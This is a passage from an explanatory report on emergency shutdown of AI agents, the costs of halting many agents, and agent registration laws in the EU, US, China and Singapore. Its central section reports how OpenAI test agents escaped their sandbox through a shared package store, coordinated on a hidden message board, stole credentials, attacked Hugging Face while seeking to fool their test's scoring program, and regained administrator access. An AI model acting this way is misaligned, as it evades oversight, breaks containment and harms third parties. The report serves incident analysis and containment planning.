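*The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* recommends repeating the drill every quarter and writing the measured time into the procedure. For example, the procedure might say that the switch normally takes 45 seconds and that the person on call should move to the next method if the agent is still active after 60. If the switch took 12 seconds last quarter and takes 47 now, something has changed in the systems between the button and the agent. The post also recommends occasional tests on the live system at a quiet time, because a test copy may not have the same delays.

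The drill should include restarting the agent. Lu would allow a restart only after someone has checked the configuration and reviewed any saved memory the agent will reuse. During the drill, the team can give the restarted agent another invoice from the same supplier to check whether the false bank account number is gone.

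## When is stopping one agent better than stopping them all?

When a team sees one agent do something wrong in a real incident, it has to decide what to do about the others before it knows the cause. In a shutdown drill, the team already knows that only the invoice agent is faulty, because someone planted the fault there.

### Local and shared faults

Stopping one agent is better when the fault is local, meaning it affects only that agent. For example, one employee's assistant may have saved a false bank account number in its notes, or the employee may have told it to email the wrong customer list. Stopping that assistant and correcting the note or instruction ends the problem. Stopping other employees' assistants too would interrupt their work without protecting anyone.

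When many agents share a fault, stopping only those that have misbehaved leaves the rest to fail later. If the fault is in the model, an agent that has behaved well so far may not have received the kind of input that triggers it. If the fault is in a shared prompt, correcting the prompt fixes new runs, but sessions already open may still contain the old instructions.

Stopping the company's agents, even all of them, does not fix a leaked credential, because the thief can still use it. The company has to revoke the credential, which also cuts off every legitimate agent that uses it.

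A framework bug can break the stop button. In Khan's tests, actions went through after the framework had marked a run as cancelled. If a team used the same button for 200 agents, it could fail for all of them, so the team would need a way to block actions from outside the framework.

A quick test can help the team tell a local fault from a shared one. The team can give the suspect input to an isolated copy of another agent, with fake accounts and none of the first agent's notes. If the copy makes the same mistake, the fault is probably shared. If it makes the mistake only after the team loads the first agent's notes, the notes probably caused it. But a local fault can spread while the team tests, for instance if the first agent copies a false note into a folder that other agents read.

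### What each stop or limit preserves

A framework-wide control stops or limits every agent on the same framework, platform or model. Some of these controls leave the agents running and only restrict what they can do.

| Control | What it preserves | What it misses | What staff must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt one instance | Every other agent's work | Copies with the same fault, and notes the instance left behind | The instance's identifier and its subagents |
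| Halt all instances of a configuration | Agents with other configurations | Other configurations that use the same model, tool or key | Everywhere the configuration runs, and what starts new runs |
| Halt all agents on a framework | Agents on other frameworks | Shadow agents elsewhere, and anyone with a leaked key | Which urgent jobs depend on the framework |
| Halt all use of a model | Agents on other models, and ordinary software | Scripts that agents have already started, and faults in tools or keys | Every route to the model, including personal keys |
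| Cap spending | All work below the cap | Harm that costs little, such as leaking a file | Normal spending, per agent and in total |
| Narrow permissions | Work that needs only the remaining permissions, such as drafting | Misuse of those permissions, and access through other credentials | Which permissions each job needs |
| Require approvals | All the work, but more slowly | Actions nobody thought to list, and bad requests that tired reviewers approve | Which actions are risky, and who can review them |

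Stopping more agents doesn't always stop all the faulty ones. Suppose the manufacturer's invoice and refund agents run on one framework and its sales assistant runs on another, but the invoice agent and the sales assistant call the same model, while the refund agent calls a different one. If the shared model is flawed, halting the first framework stops the refund agent unnecessarily and leaves the sales assistant running. The company should stop the agents that use the suspect part, which in this case are the two that call the shared model.

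Limits also need to match the kind of fault. If 200 agents share a fault and each has a spending cap of $1,000 a day, together they can still spend $200,000 a day. A cap on their total spending would prevent this, but one faulty agent could then use up the whole allowance and stall the others.

Approvals can overwhelm the people who give them. If 200 assistants each send 15 emails a day to outsiders, and a reviewer needs a minute for each, the company needs 50 hours of reviewing a day. It could instead require approval only for emails with attachments to new recipients, which might number a hundred a day. That would stop an assistant from sending the customer list to a stranger as an attachment, but not from pasting it into the message.

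### A threshold for stopping the rest

Suppose a team has stopped an assistant that misbehaved, while *n* similar assistants are still running. Let *p* be the probability that they share the fault. For each running assistant, let *c* be the loss from halting it until the team knows the cause, and *h* the loss from leaving it running for that time if the fault is shared. Leaving it running causes no loss if the fault is local.

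Halting all the others costs *nc*, while leaving them running costs *pnh* on average. Halting is therefore cheaper when:

pnh > nc, or p > c/h

If *c* is $50 and *h* is $1,000, the team should halt the others when the probability of a shared fault exceeds 5%. This threshold is the same for any number of agents because the cost of halting them and the expected loss from leaving them running both grow in proportion to that number. With 200 other assistants, halting costs $10,000. Leaving them running costs $4,000 on average if the probability is 2%, and $40,000 if it is 20%.

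Under this rule, many stops will turn out to be unnecessary. If the team halts the other agents whenever there is a 10% chance that the fault is shared, the fault will be local in nine out of ten cases. The stops are still worthwhile because the tenth stop prevents a much larger loss.

The loss *h* should include only harm that a halt would prevent. If half of the $1,000 would come from payments that the bank has already accepted, halting saves only $500 per agent and the threshold rises to 10%.

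A good limit can raise the threshold for a full halt much further. Suppose requiring approvals costs $5 per agent and prevents 80% of the harm, or $800. This is better than doing nothing once the probability exceeds 0.625% ($5 ÷ $800). Moving from approvals to a full halt costs another $45 per agent and prevents the remaining $200 of harm, so it makes sense only above 22.5% ($45 ÷ $200). Between those two probabilities, the company should keep the agents running under the limit.

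The hardest number to estimate is usually *p*. The test on an isolated copy can change it a great deal. Suppose the team starts with a probability of 4%, and expects the copy to repeat the mistake half the time if the fault is shared but only 1% of the time if it is local. If the copy repeats the mistake, the probability rises to about 68%:

(0.04 × 0.5) ÷ (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.01) ≈ 0.68

If the copy behaves correctly, the probability falls to about 2%. One test could therefore be enough to decide, as long as it finishes before the other agents do the damage.

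### When the simple rule fails

**Outages that compound.** Staff can often cover for a few missing agents but not for hundreds. Suppose halting *n* agents costs $50*n* + $0.50*n*², so that each additional halt costs more than the last. The threshold then depends on the number of agents:

| Agents to halt | Total cost of halting | Loss if left running with a shared fault | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
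| 10 | $550 | $10,000 | 5.5% |
| 200 | $30,000 | $200,000 | 15% |
| 1,000 | $550,000 | $1,000,000 | 55% |

Halting only some of the agents may be best. If the probability of a shared fault is 10%, halting all 200 costs $30,000 and avoids an expected loss of $20,000. But halting 50 costs $3,750 and avoids an expected loss of $5,000. The team should start with agents that have dangerous permissions or whose work can wait.

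**Catastrophic harm.** One assistant that sends the whole customer database to a criminal does about as much damage as 200 that do. If the leak would cost $5 million and halting all 200 assistants would cost $10,000, halting them is worthwhile when the probability of the leak exceeds 0.2%. Halting half of them may achieve little, because any of the others could still send the database.

Average costs are also a poor guide when the company couldn't survive the loss or when people could be hurt. At a probability of 0.1%, the expected loss from the leak is $5,000, which is too low to justify halting the agents under the rule. A company that the leak would bankrupt should probably halt them anyway, because once bankrupt it couldn't benefit from the money it saved on other occasions.

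The team could also stop a smaller group. Suppose 30 of the 200 assistants use the newly updated search tool that the faulty one used. The team puts the probability of a shared fault at 20% for those 30 and at 1% for the other 170.

| Decision | Cost of halting | Expected loss from agents still running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt none | $0 | $7,700 | $7,700 |
| Halt all 200 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
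| Halt the 30 with the new tool | $1,500 | $1,700 | $3,200 |

Halting the group is by far the cheapest option, but the company can do it only if its inventory shows which agents use which version of the tool. Otherwise, it has to choose one of the other two options.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran with reduced safeguards so that the test would measure their full abilities. They were not deployed to customers.

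About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. The agents were not supposed to have direct internet access or communicate with each other, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store OpenAI hosted internally.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in Artifactory. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, because OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for the store. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

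The agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. The leaders handling the response didn't know about the board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed on July 7.

The fullest account of what the agents did next is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new tests. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory and used a folder's name to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent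 more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents chose names, set up mailboxes and assigned each other work. They used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with shared tools, with mixed success. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more computing budget left. While the newer agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

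Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how to fool the test's scoring program. The agents had already worked out the secret codes that would have earned full marks, but they expected the program to check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software to read secret keys and then run their own code. They eventually ran code on 41 of the company's production data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

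*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The 700 agents averaged only about 25 recorded actions each, so a limit of 50 actions per agent might have let much of the attack continue. The agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be connected with tests of this kind.

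Hugging Face contained an intrusion by AI agents without identifying any of them, because it controlled the systems and credentials they were using. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion was flagged by a monitoring system that uses AI to sort security alerts and connect related ones. Staff then fixed the security flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Three days later, Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

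**How OpenAI stopped it.** OpenAI's decisive alert came on July 19, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. It concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, where agents were by then gaining control of a research cluster. OpenAI connected this to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and its controls became broader as it learned more:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or limited | Level | What remained |
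|---|---|---|---|
| July 5–6 | Artifactory, until it was rebuilt without the shared credential | Shared tool and credential | Other flaws in Artifactory, which agents were using by July 8 |
| July 19–20 | All ExploitGym runs | One kind of task | Other work with the research model |
| July 20 | Network access from research sandboxes, and their use of Artifactory | Limit on a whole platform | Work that needed neither |
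| By July 23 | All known work with the research model's family | Model family | One little-used version, which OpenAI found and shut down on July 29 |
| July 25 | All training and use of the research model and models derived from it | Model and its descendants | GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's other products |

Even halting a whole model family depends on an inventory, as shown by the version that OpenAI missed until July 29. OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from the public, although some of the agents ran on it. This seems reasonable, because customers were using it with safeguards that the test had left out. In OpenAI's later experiments, running agents with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions in some cases reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

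### What individual identifiers would have changed

Many agents shared one credential, so OpenAI couldn't use it to tell them apart. With separate credentials, staff could more easily have seen on June 27 how many agents were using the message board and which were scanning the network. The activity might then have looked more serious, though staff already knew about the board and still let the run continue.

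Individual identifiers would also have made the investigation easier. Wijk and colleagues had to match messages to about 1,300 long transcripts, and their analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. At first they weren't sure that each name on the board belonged to one agent. The agents also had trouble identifying each other. After one accidentally impersonated another on July 13, at least 19 posted cryptographic keys and began signing messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

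Identifiers would have helped Hugging Face much less. The agents logged in with its users' credentials and sent commands through a hijacked machine that another company's customer was renting. Any label OpenAI had attached to their normal requests would probably have been lost on the way, and the agents had no reason to attach one themselves.

Stopping individual agents would not have been enough either. Once the 14 credentials were on the board, stopping the agent that found them would not have removed them. One event gives some idea of what a larger stop might have achieved. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended them, but they don't know what it was.

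Activity fell sharply after that, but the attack continued. According to OpenAI's timeline, the remaining agents joined Hugging Face's private network late that evening and downloaded its source code early the next morning. Later on July 13, they also stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens. It's hard to tell how much of the drop in activity came from removing the leaders, partly because the agents had also been turning away from Hugging Face after finding little there about the scoring program. But the episode suggests that removing the leaders of such a group can slow it without stopping it.

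The board and the stolen material also outlasted the agents that left them. Wijk and colleagues found that a later group of agents discovered the board and copied the signing method. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access.

A better target would have been the agents with impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Halting only the agents assigned to these 198 tasks could have removed most of the pressure to cheat and let most of the test continue. That is easier to see in hindsight, and agents with other tasks might still have found the board. Once agents were attacking outside companies, halting the whole test was the right choice.

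Identifiers could have helped separate the agents that refused to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that called the attack unethical and declined to join. A business might have good reason to keep such agents running. OpenAI had little reason to take that risk in this test, because nobody depended on the agents' work and the test could be run again later. The cost *c* was small and the possible harm *h* was large, so even a slight suspicion of a shared fault would have justified stopping them all.

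Tests also differ from ordinary use because, as Lu notes, evaluators may let an expected failure continue inside a secure environment to study it. Lu adds that they should stop if the containment is threatened. By that standard, OpenAI should have stopped the June 27 run, because its agents were already using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. But stopping that run alone might not have prevented the July attack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs and built a new message board after OpenAI had erased the old one.

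### Do kill switches contain incidents?

*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article on TechRadar, argues that "the kill switch is dead" but containment isn't (Smith, 2026). The July incident supports part of this argument. OpenAI stopped its test, but only after the agents had spent days inside another company's systems. The shutdown couldn't undo what had already happened there, just as it couldn't reverse a completed payment.

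A stop also depends on someone deciding to use it. On June 27, OpenAI had a faulty run and an alert, but the staff who could have acted did not, so a faster switch would have made no difference.

But containment also failed. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, yet the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. After OpenAI blocked one route, they found others within days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Once agents had taken over part of OpenAI's research cluster on July 19, stronger containment could no longer help, and the company had to stop the runs that were producing those agents.

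The argument is therefore a strong reason not to rely on a kill switch alone, but little reason to go without one. Earlier detection might have made the biggest difference in July. OpenAI had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

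OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, staff who are unsure would stop a run rather than let it continue, as happened on June 27. The company is also building tools to halt tests by type of work, agent or task, which would let staff stop a suspect group without first listing every agent in it.

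The 30-minute rule is better suited to research than to hospitals or banks, where an unnecessary stop may itself cause harm. Half an hour is also long enough for an agent that acts every three seconds to take 600 actions, so the most dangerous permissions need limits that take effect before anyone responds.

### The cost of a broad shutdown

Some US lawmakers want AI companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that such shutdowns could disrupt work around the world and advises organizations to have a plan. A company that depends on a model may get little warning before the provider shuts the model down, and it can't exempt its own agents.

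Even in research, a broad halt can be expensive and disruptive. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that its first emergency controls would slow its research. It later paused part of the training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI described the costs and delays as significant but didn't quantify them.

A business also has to deal with the work that piles up during a halt. Suppose the manufacturer receives 400 invoices a day, its agent can process 500 and its clerks can process 100 by hand. A two-day halt leaves 600 invoices waiting. After the restart, the agent can process only 100 more invoices a day than arrive, so it needs six days to catch up. A week-long halt leaves 2,100 invoices, which take three weeks to clear. Some suppliers may stop delivering before they are paid.

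The manufacturer can reduce these costs by deciding in advance which work must continue. It might have clerks handle only invoices due within three days and let the rest wait. A replacement agent that takes over the urgent work must not share the suspect part with the stopped agent. Switching to another company's model helps if the first model is flawed, but not if the fault is in the prompt or the bank key that both agents use.

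If the manufacturer's software automatically switches to a second model whenever the first is unavailable, blocking the first model may only move the faulty agent to the second. The company should therefore be able to turn off this backup for one agent while leaving it on for the others.

Good records also make a halt less disruptive. Lu points out that a shutdown is more likely to interrupt unrelated work when an organization's records of what its agents have started are incomplete. The manufacturer could resume agents in small groups as it clears them, beginning with those that don't use the suspect part. It could wait until the end to restore their ability to make payments.

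## What do laws require to be identified and registered?

Whether the law requires a company to keep records of its agents depends on where it operates and what the agents do. As of December 2026, a European Union law was due to make companies register certain AI systems from late 2027, after lawmakers postponed the duty. Two bills in the US Congress would deal with agents more directly, but neither had become law. China already required some public-facing services to file their algorithms with the government, while Singapore had issued voluntary guidance. These measures cover products, providers or an organization's own lists, and none would give a public authority a list of running agents.

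### Which agents the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call this a deliberate choice. The Act regulates AI systems whatever their design, so lawmakers don't have to rewrite the definition when designs change. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. An agent meets every part of this definition.

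The Act regulates the model separately, so if the manufacturer builds its invoice agent on another company's model, the model's developer and the agent's provider have different duties. A company that uses an AI system is its "deployer" and has duties of its own. The manufacturer built the invoice agent for itself, so it is both provider and deployer.

The heaviest duties, including registration, apply to high-risk systems. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. They sort common agents into nine categories, including these four:

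| Agent | Typical actions | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks applicants, drafts rejections | Yes |
| Finance | Reads invoices, routes them for approval, triggers payments | Normally no, but yes if it assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Customer service | Answers questions, issues refunds | Normally no, but yes if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys software | Normally no, though product-security law may apply to the code |

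The EU register would therefore leave out the invoice agent, even though it can send money to a criminal. It would include a recruitment agent that only ranks applicants and can't send emails. That makes sense for a law about safety and fundamental rights, but a bank investigating a bad payment would get no help from the register.

A company can also end up with a high-risk agent without noticing. If someone in the manufacturer's personnel department used a no-code tool to build an agent that ranks job applicants, the manufacturer could become the provider of a high-risk system, but its legal department couldn't register the agent if it didn't know the agent existed.

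### What goes into the EU database

Article 49 of the AI Act requires a provider to register itself and its system in an EU database before it sells a high-risk system or puts it to use. This covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, but not AI that counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Public authorities that use a listed system must also register that use, but private employers don't have to.

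A provider can decide that a system in one of these fields isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. An agent that only finds a free hour for each job interview might qualify for this exemption. The exemption never covers an agent that profiles people, which rules out most agents that rank applicants. A provider that relies on the exemption must still register the system.

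Each entry gives the provider's name and contact details, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, and whether it is still on the market. Most entries will be public. Those about law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and those about critical infrastructure go into national registers.

Each entry in the database describes a product, so the database won't list individual instances. Suppose a software company sells one recruitment agent to 500 employers, 20 of which are public authorities, and each employer runs ten instances. The company makes one entry and the 20 authorities register their use, so the database holds 21 records for 5,000 instances. A rejected applicant could find out from the database who made the agent, but not which instance read the application. That information might be in the logs that the Act requires high-risk systems to generate.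 Deployers have to keep those logs for at least six months, but they don't publish them.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Registration depends on whether a system is high-risk, so in practice it is delayed too.

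When the European Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, it also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems they consider exempt. Parliament and the member states kept the requirement. Without it, a provider that wrongly exempted its recruitment agent would have left no public record of that decision.

### Starting from a list of actions

Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider should begin with an exhaustive inventory of its agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Classifying the agent's architecture is much less useful, because most agents have a similar design and the law applies based on what they do.

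Data protection law applies to the invoice agent when it reads a supplier's contact details. If the finance team gave it a tool for checking whether individual customers can pay their bills, it might become a high-risk system under the AI Act. A sales agent that publishes posts may fall under the EU's rules for online platforms, and a coding agent's work may fall under product-security law if it ends up in something the company sells. Adding one tool can change an agent's legal position even if its name, owner and model stay the same.

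This inventory lists what agents do, whereas the inventories described earlier list which agents exist. If 3,000 running copies share one configuration, a single list of actions could cover them all. The manufacturer could keep both kinds of inventory in one place, since the record it needs for stopping the invoice agent already includes the agent's tools and data, but it would have to add the people affected.

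Even when an agent chooses its own steps, a company can exhaustively list what each tool and credential permits without predicting what the agent will do with them. The list stays accurate only if something other than the model enforces the limits. Nannini and colleagues also want to restrict an agent's privileges outside the model.

Changes in behavior are harder to handle. Under the Act, a provider must reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. An agent with memory may behave differently after six months even though nobody has edited it. Nannini and colleagues see no clear boundary between adaptation the provider anticipated and a substantial modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts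 in ways nobody can trace.

That is an interpretation, and regulators may be more lenient. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents, and its help desk described its views on them as preliminary.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

In the United States, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would give NIST a year from enactment to write standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents. NIST already has a project on agent identity.

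The two probably introduced the bill on Wednesday, September 9, the date given in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on Thursday, September 3, that they were introducing it that day, but Axios was reporting a plan, while the later date comes from the sponsor.

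According to Gottheimer's office, the standards would explain how an organization can:

- keep a continuous inventory of every agent operating on its systems
- verify who built and who operates each agent, without relying only on the vendor's word
- monitor agents as they run, and detect hostile instructions, data theft and behavior outside approved limits
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access, actions and interactions at any time

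The inventory provision covers agents that operate on an organization's systems, whoever put them there. A hospital would have to look for agents that its employees started and agents that a vendor built into its scheduling software. Compliance therefore depends partly on discovery, which is difficult because no single search finds every shadow agent.

The identity provision is also demanding, because a vendor can sign a false statement. To avoid relying on the vendor's statements alone, NIST would have to decide what other evidence to accept, such as an independent test or a check of the running code.

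A company could probably satisfy the revocation part of the provision with a switch that cuts off an agent's access but leaves its process running. The sponsor's summary doesn't mention ending the process, cancelling queued work or recalling instructions that another company has already accepted. NIST could cover these in the standards.

The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, according to Axios. Federal agencies and contractors, however, would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. A manufacturer that sold parts to the Army would probably need to comply to win new contracts, while one that sold only to private distributors could ignore the standards, though customers and insurers might come to expect them.

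As its sponsors describe it, the bill has no licensing authority and no penalty for private companies that never list their agents. It resembles a safety standard that the government applies to its own agents and recommends to everyone else. Gottheimer describes the bill more ambitiously, as putting "a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" (quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026), but a state issues driver's licenses and punishes people who drive without one.

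Lawler contrasts the bill with proposals to pause AI development, arguing that a moratorium "does not inventory the agents already on a hospital network or a utility system." That is true, but a pause and an inventory address different risks, and a country could have both.

Several of the bill's supporters stand to gain from it. Palo Alto Networks sells security software, and GoDaddy sells domain names. Infoblox, which sells domain name services to companies, praised the bill for promoting agent discovery methods that build on the domain name system. Their interest doesn't make the idea wrong, but domain names have the weakness Drake identified, which is that companies only lease them.

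### A list of "all AI agents"

Axios quotes the bill as calling for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents". A similarly worded June 2026 amendment to the annual defense bill also calls for a list of "all AI agents" without a rule for counting them.

The company with assistants for 200 employees could therefore report anything from 1 configuration to 3,000 running copies. If two contractors with identical systems reported 1 and 3,000, an official comparing them might conclude that the second had a serious problem. A contractor that reported no agents because it called them "workflows" could mislead the official even more.

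The word "continuous" makes the choice harder. A company can keep a continuous list of configurations, which change every few weeks, but a continuous list of subagents that exist for 20 seconds would be an activity log.

NIST could solve this without new legislation by specifying what to count for each purpose, such as deployments for the inventory and instances for incident records. It would also need to define the minimum features that make a system an agent, so that contractors don't list every nightly script or leave out an agent by renaming it.

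Congress had not settled the defense bill by late November. On November 24, Representative Yassamin Ansari was still calling on congressional leaders to close critical AI security gaps in the bill, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would make registration a condition of access for agents that act for consumers on large websites. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, building on a discussion draft from June 29, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The full name is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act, and the draft's stated purpose is to promote competition.

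The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, defines a "custodial user agent" as a software-based agent that a user has expressly authorized to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. The authorization must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. The definition doesn't mention AI, so a simple script that reorders printer ink could qualify. The manufacturer's invoice agent probably wouldn't, because the draft gives individual users of consumer platforms the right to appoint an agent.

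Online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year would have to let users appoint agents to manage their purchases, posts and account settings. These large platforms would also have to provide an interface for those agents on fair terms. An agent would get no more access than its user has.

Before an agent can use that interface, its provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. The process could work like this for a company that offers shopping agents:

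1. The company registers, perhaps by attesting that it meets the FTC's terms.
2. The FTC, or an independent certification body that it recognizes, evaluates the registration within 180 days.
3. A customer authorizes an agent, and the platform verifies the request.
4. The agent shops for the customer and keeps a record of its actions, which the customer can ask to see.
5. If the customer withdraws consent, the platform can cut off the agent.

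The draft requires registration before access, but it doesn't clearly require the evaluation to come first. An agent might therefore work for months under a provider whose claims nobody had checked.

Under the June draft, providers register rather than individual agents, although Warner's office describes the result as an FTC registry for trusted AI agents in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). A company with 100,000 customers' agents would register once, and the registry wouldn't show which of those agents had placed a fraudulent order. The agents' own records might show this. The draft also directs NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and registration status.

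The FTC could deregister a provider if the provider or one of its agents broke its duties. That would end access for all of the provider's agents, including those that had not broken any duties. A platform, by contrast, can refuse a single agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud.

People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers. A hobbyist with a home-made shopping agent would have to register with the federal government to use the new interface. Self-attestation might make registration quick, but the FTC would then hold a list of private individuals who run their own agents, which raises the privacy concerns that Chan and colleagues described.

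**Duties to the user.** An agent must protect the user's data, follow the user's directions and not benefit at the user's expense. It may not pass its authority to another company's agent unless the user has specifically agreed, and the second agent then has the same duties. This would regulate delegation to another company's agent but not to subagents that the same company runs, so a provider could still start hundreds of them without asking the user.

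The FTC would treat violations like breaches of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. If a faulty update made 3,000 customers' agents buy the wrong goods, the provider could face 3,000 violations.

Under the draft, Amazon would almost certainly count as a large platform. It would have to offer Perplexity's shopping assistant a way to access its platform only if Perplexity registered. Amazon could also turn the assistant away for failing reasonable security standards, but it would have to explain its reasons to Perplexity and report them to the FTC. The draft suggests giving Perplexity 14 days to fix the problem, and Perplexity could appeal to the FTC.

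Chan and colleagues had this kind of incentive in mind, because an honest provider gains something by identifying itself. It has less effect on a provider that prefers to hide, since an agent that passes for a person doesn't need the interface. Another bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, would instead require AI-powered web crawlers to disclose their identity and purpose when they visit websites, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). Websites would still have trouble detecting crawlers that don't comply.

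Warner cited the Hugging Face incident when introducing the AI AGENT Act, on the same day OpenAI disclosed that its agents were involved. The draft would not have required anyone to register those agents, because they were in an internal test and no consumer had authorized them.

### China and Singapore

China's binding rules require companies to register services. Since March 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms and similar systems that can influence public opinion or mobilize people. They must file within ten working days of launching the service and then display the filing number. Rules from 2023 apply the same requirement to generative AI services with that kind of influence.

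A company that offers a popular personal assistant to the Chinese public may therefore have to file, even if no one calls the assistant an agent. The 2023 rules exempt organizations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an invoice agent like the manufacturer's. A filing identifies the provider and the algorithm, so two users who have trouble with the same assistant would find the same filing number, even if their sessions were unrelated.

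Singapore's guidance covers individual agents in much more detail. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, recommends giving each agent its own identity and tying it to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that someone is accountable. Under the framework, organizations should record who delegated which permissions, and users generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

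In the earlier example, this would mean Priya couldn't authorize the invoice agent to open payroll files that she can't open. The framework also advises organizations to plan how to take a malfunctioning agent offline. It covers more of what the manufacturer needs than the EU database or the Chinese filing system does, but it is voluntary and creates no public registry. A company that ignored it could still be liable under other laws for the harm its agents caused.

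### The rules compared

The two US bills appear here as their sponsors have described or drafted them.

| Measure and status in December 2026 | Unit registered | Who registers | Who can see the record | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in force, but registration postponed to December 2027 | High-risk AI system | Provider; public authorities also register their use | The public, with restricted sections | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for providers, whichever is higher; lower limits for small companies |
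| Stop Rogue AI Act: bill | "All AI agents", with the unit left to NIST | Each organization keeps its own inventory | The organization | None for most; contractors could lose federal work |
| AI AGENT Act: bill | Provider of consumer agents | The provider, including people who run their own agent | The FTC; platforms could check registration status | Deregistration, loss of platform access and FTC fines |
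| Chinese algorithm filing: in force | Algorithm behind a public-facing service | Service provider | The regulator; the public can see basic details | Warnings, suspension or fines |
| Singapore's framework: voluntary | None; recommends an identity for each agent | Nobody | The organization | None |

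## Who can be required to switch agents off?

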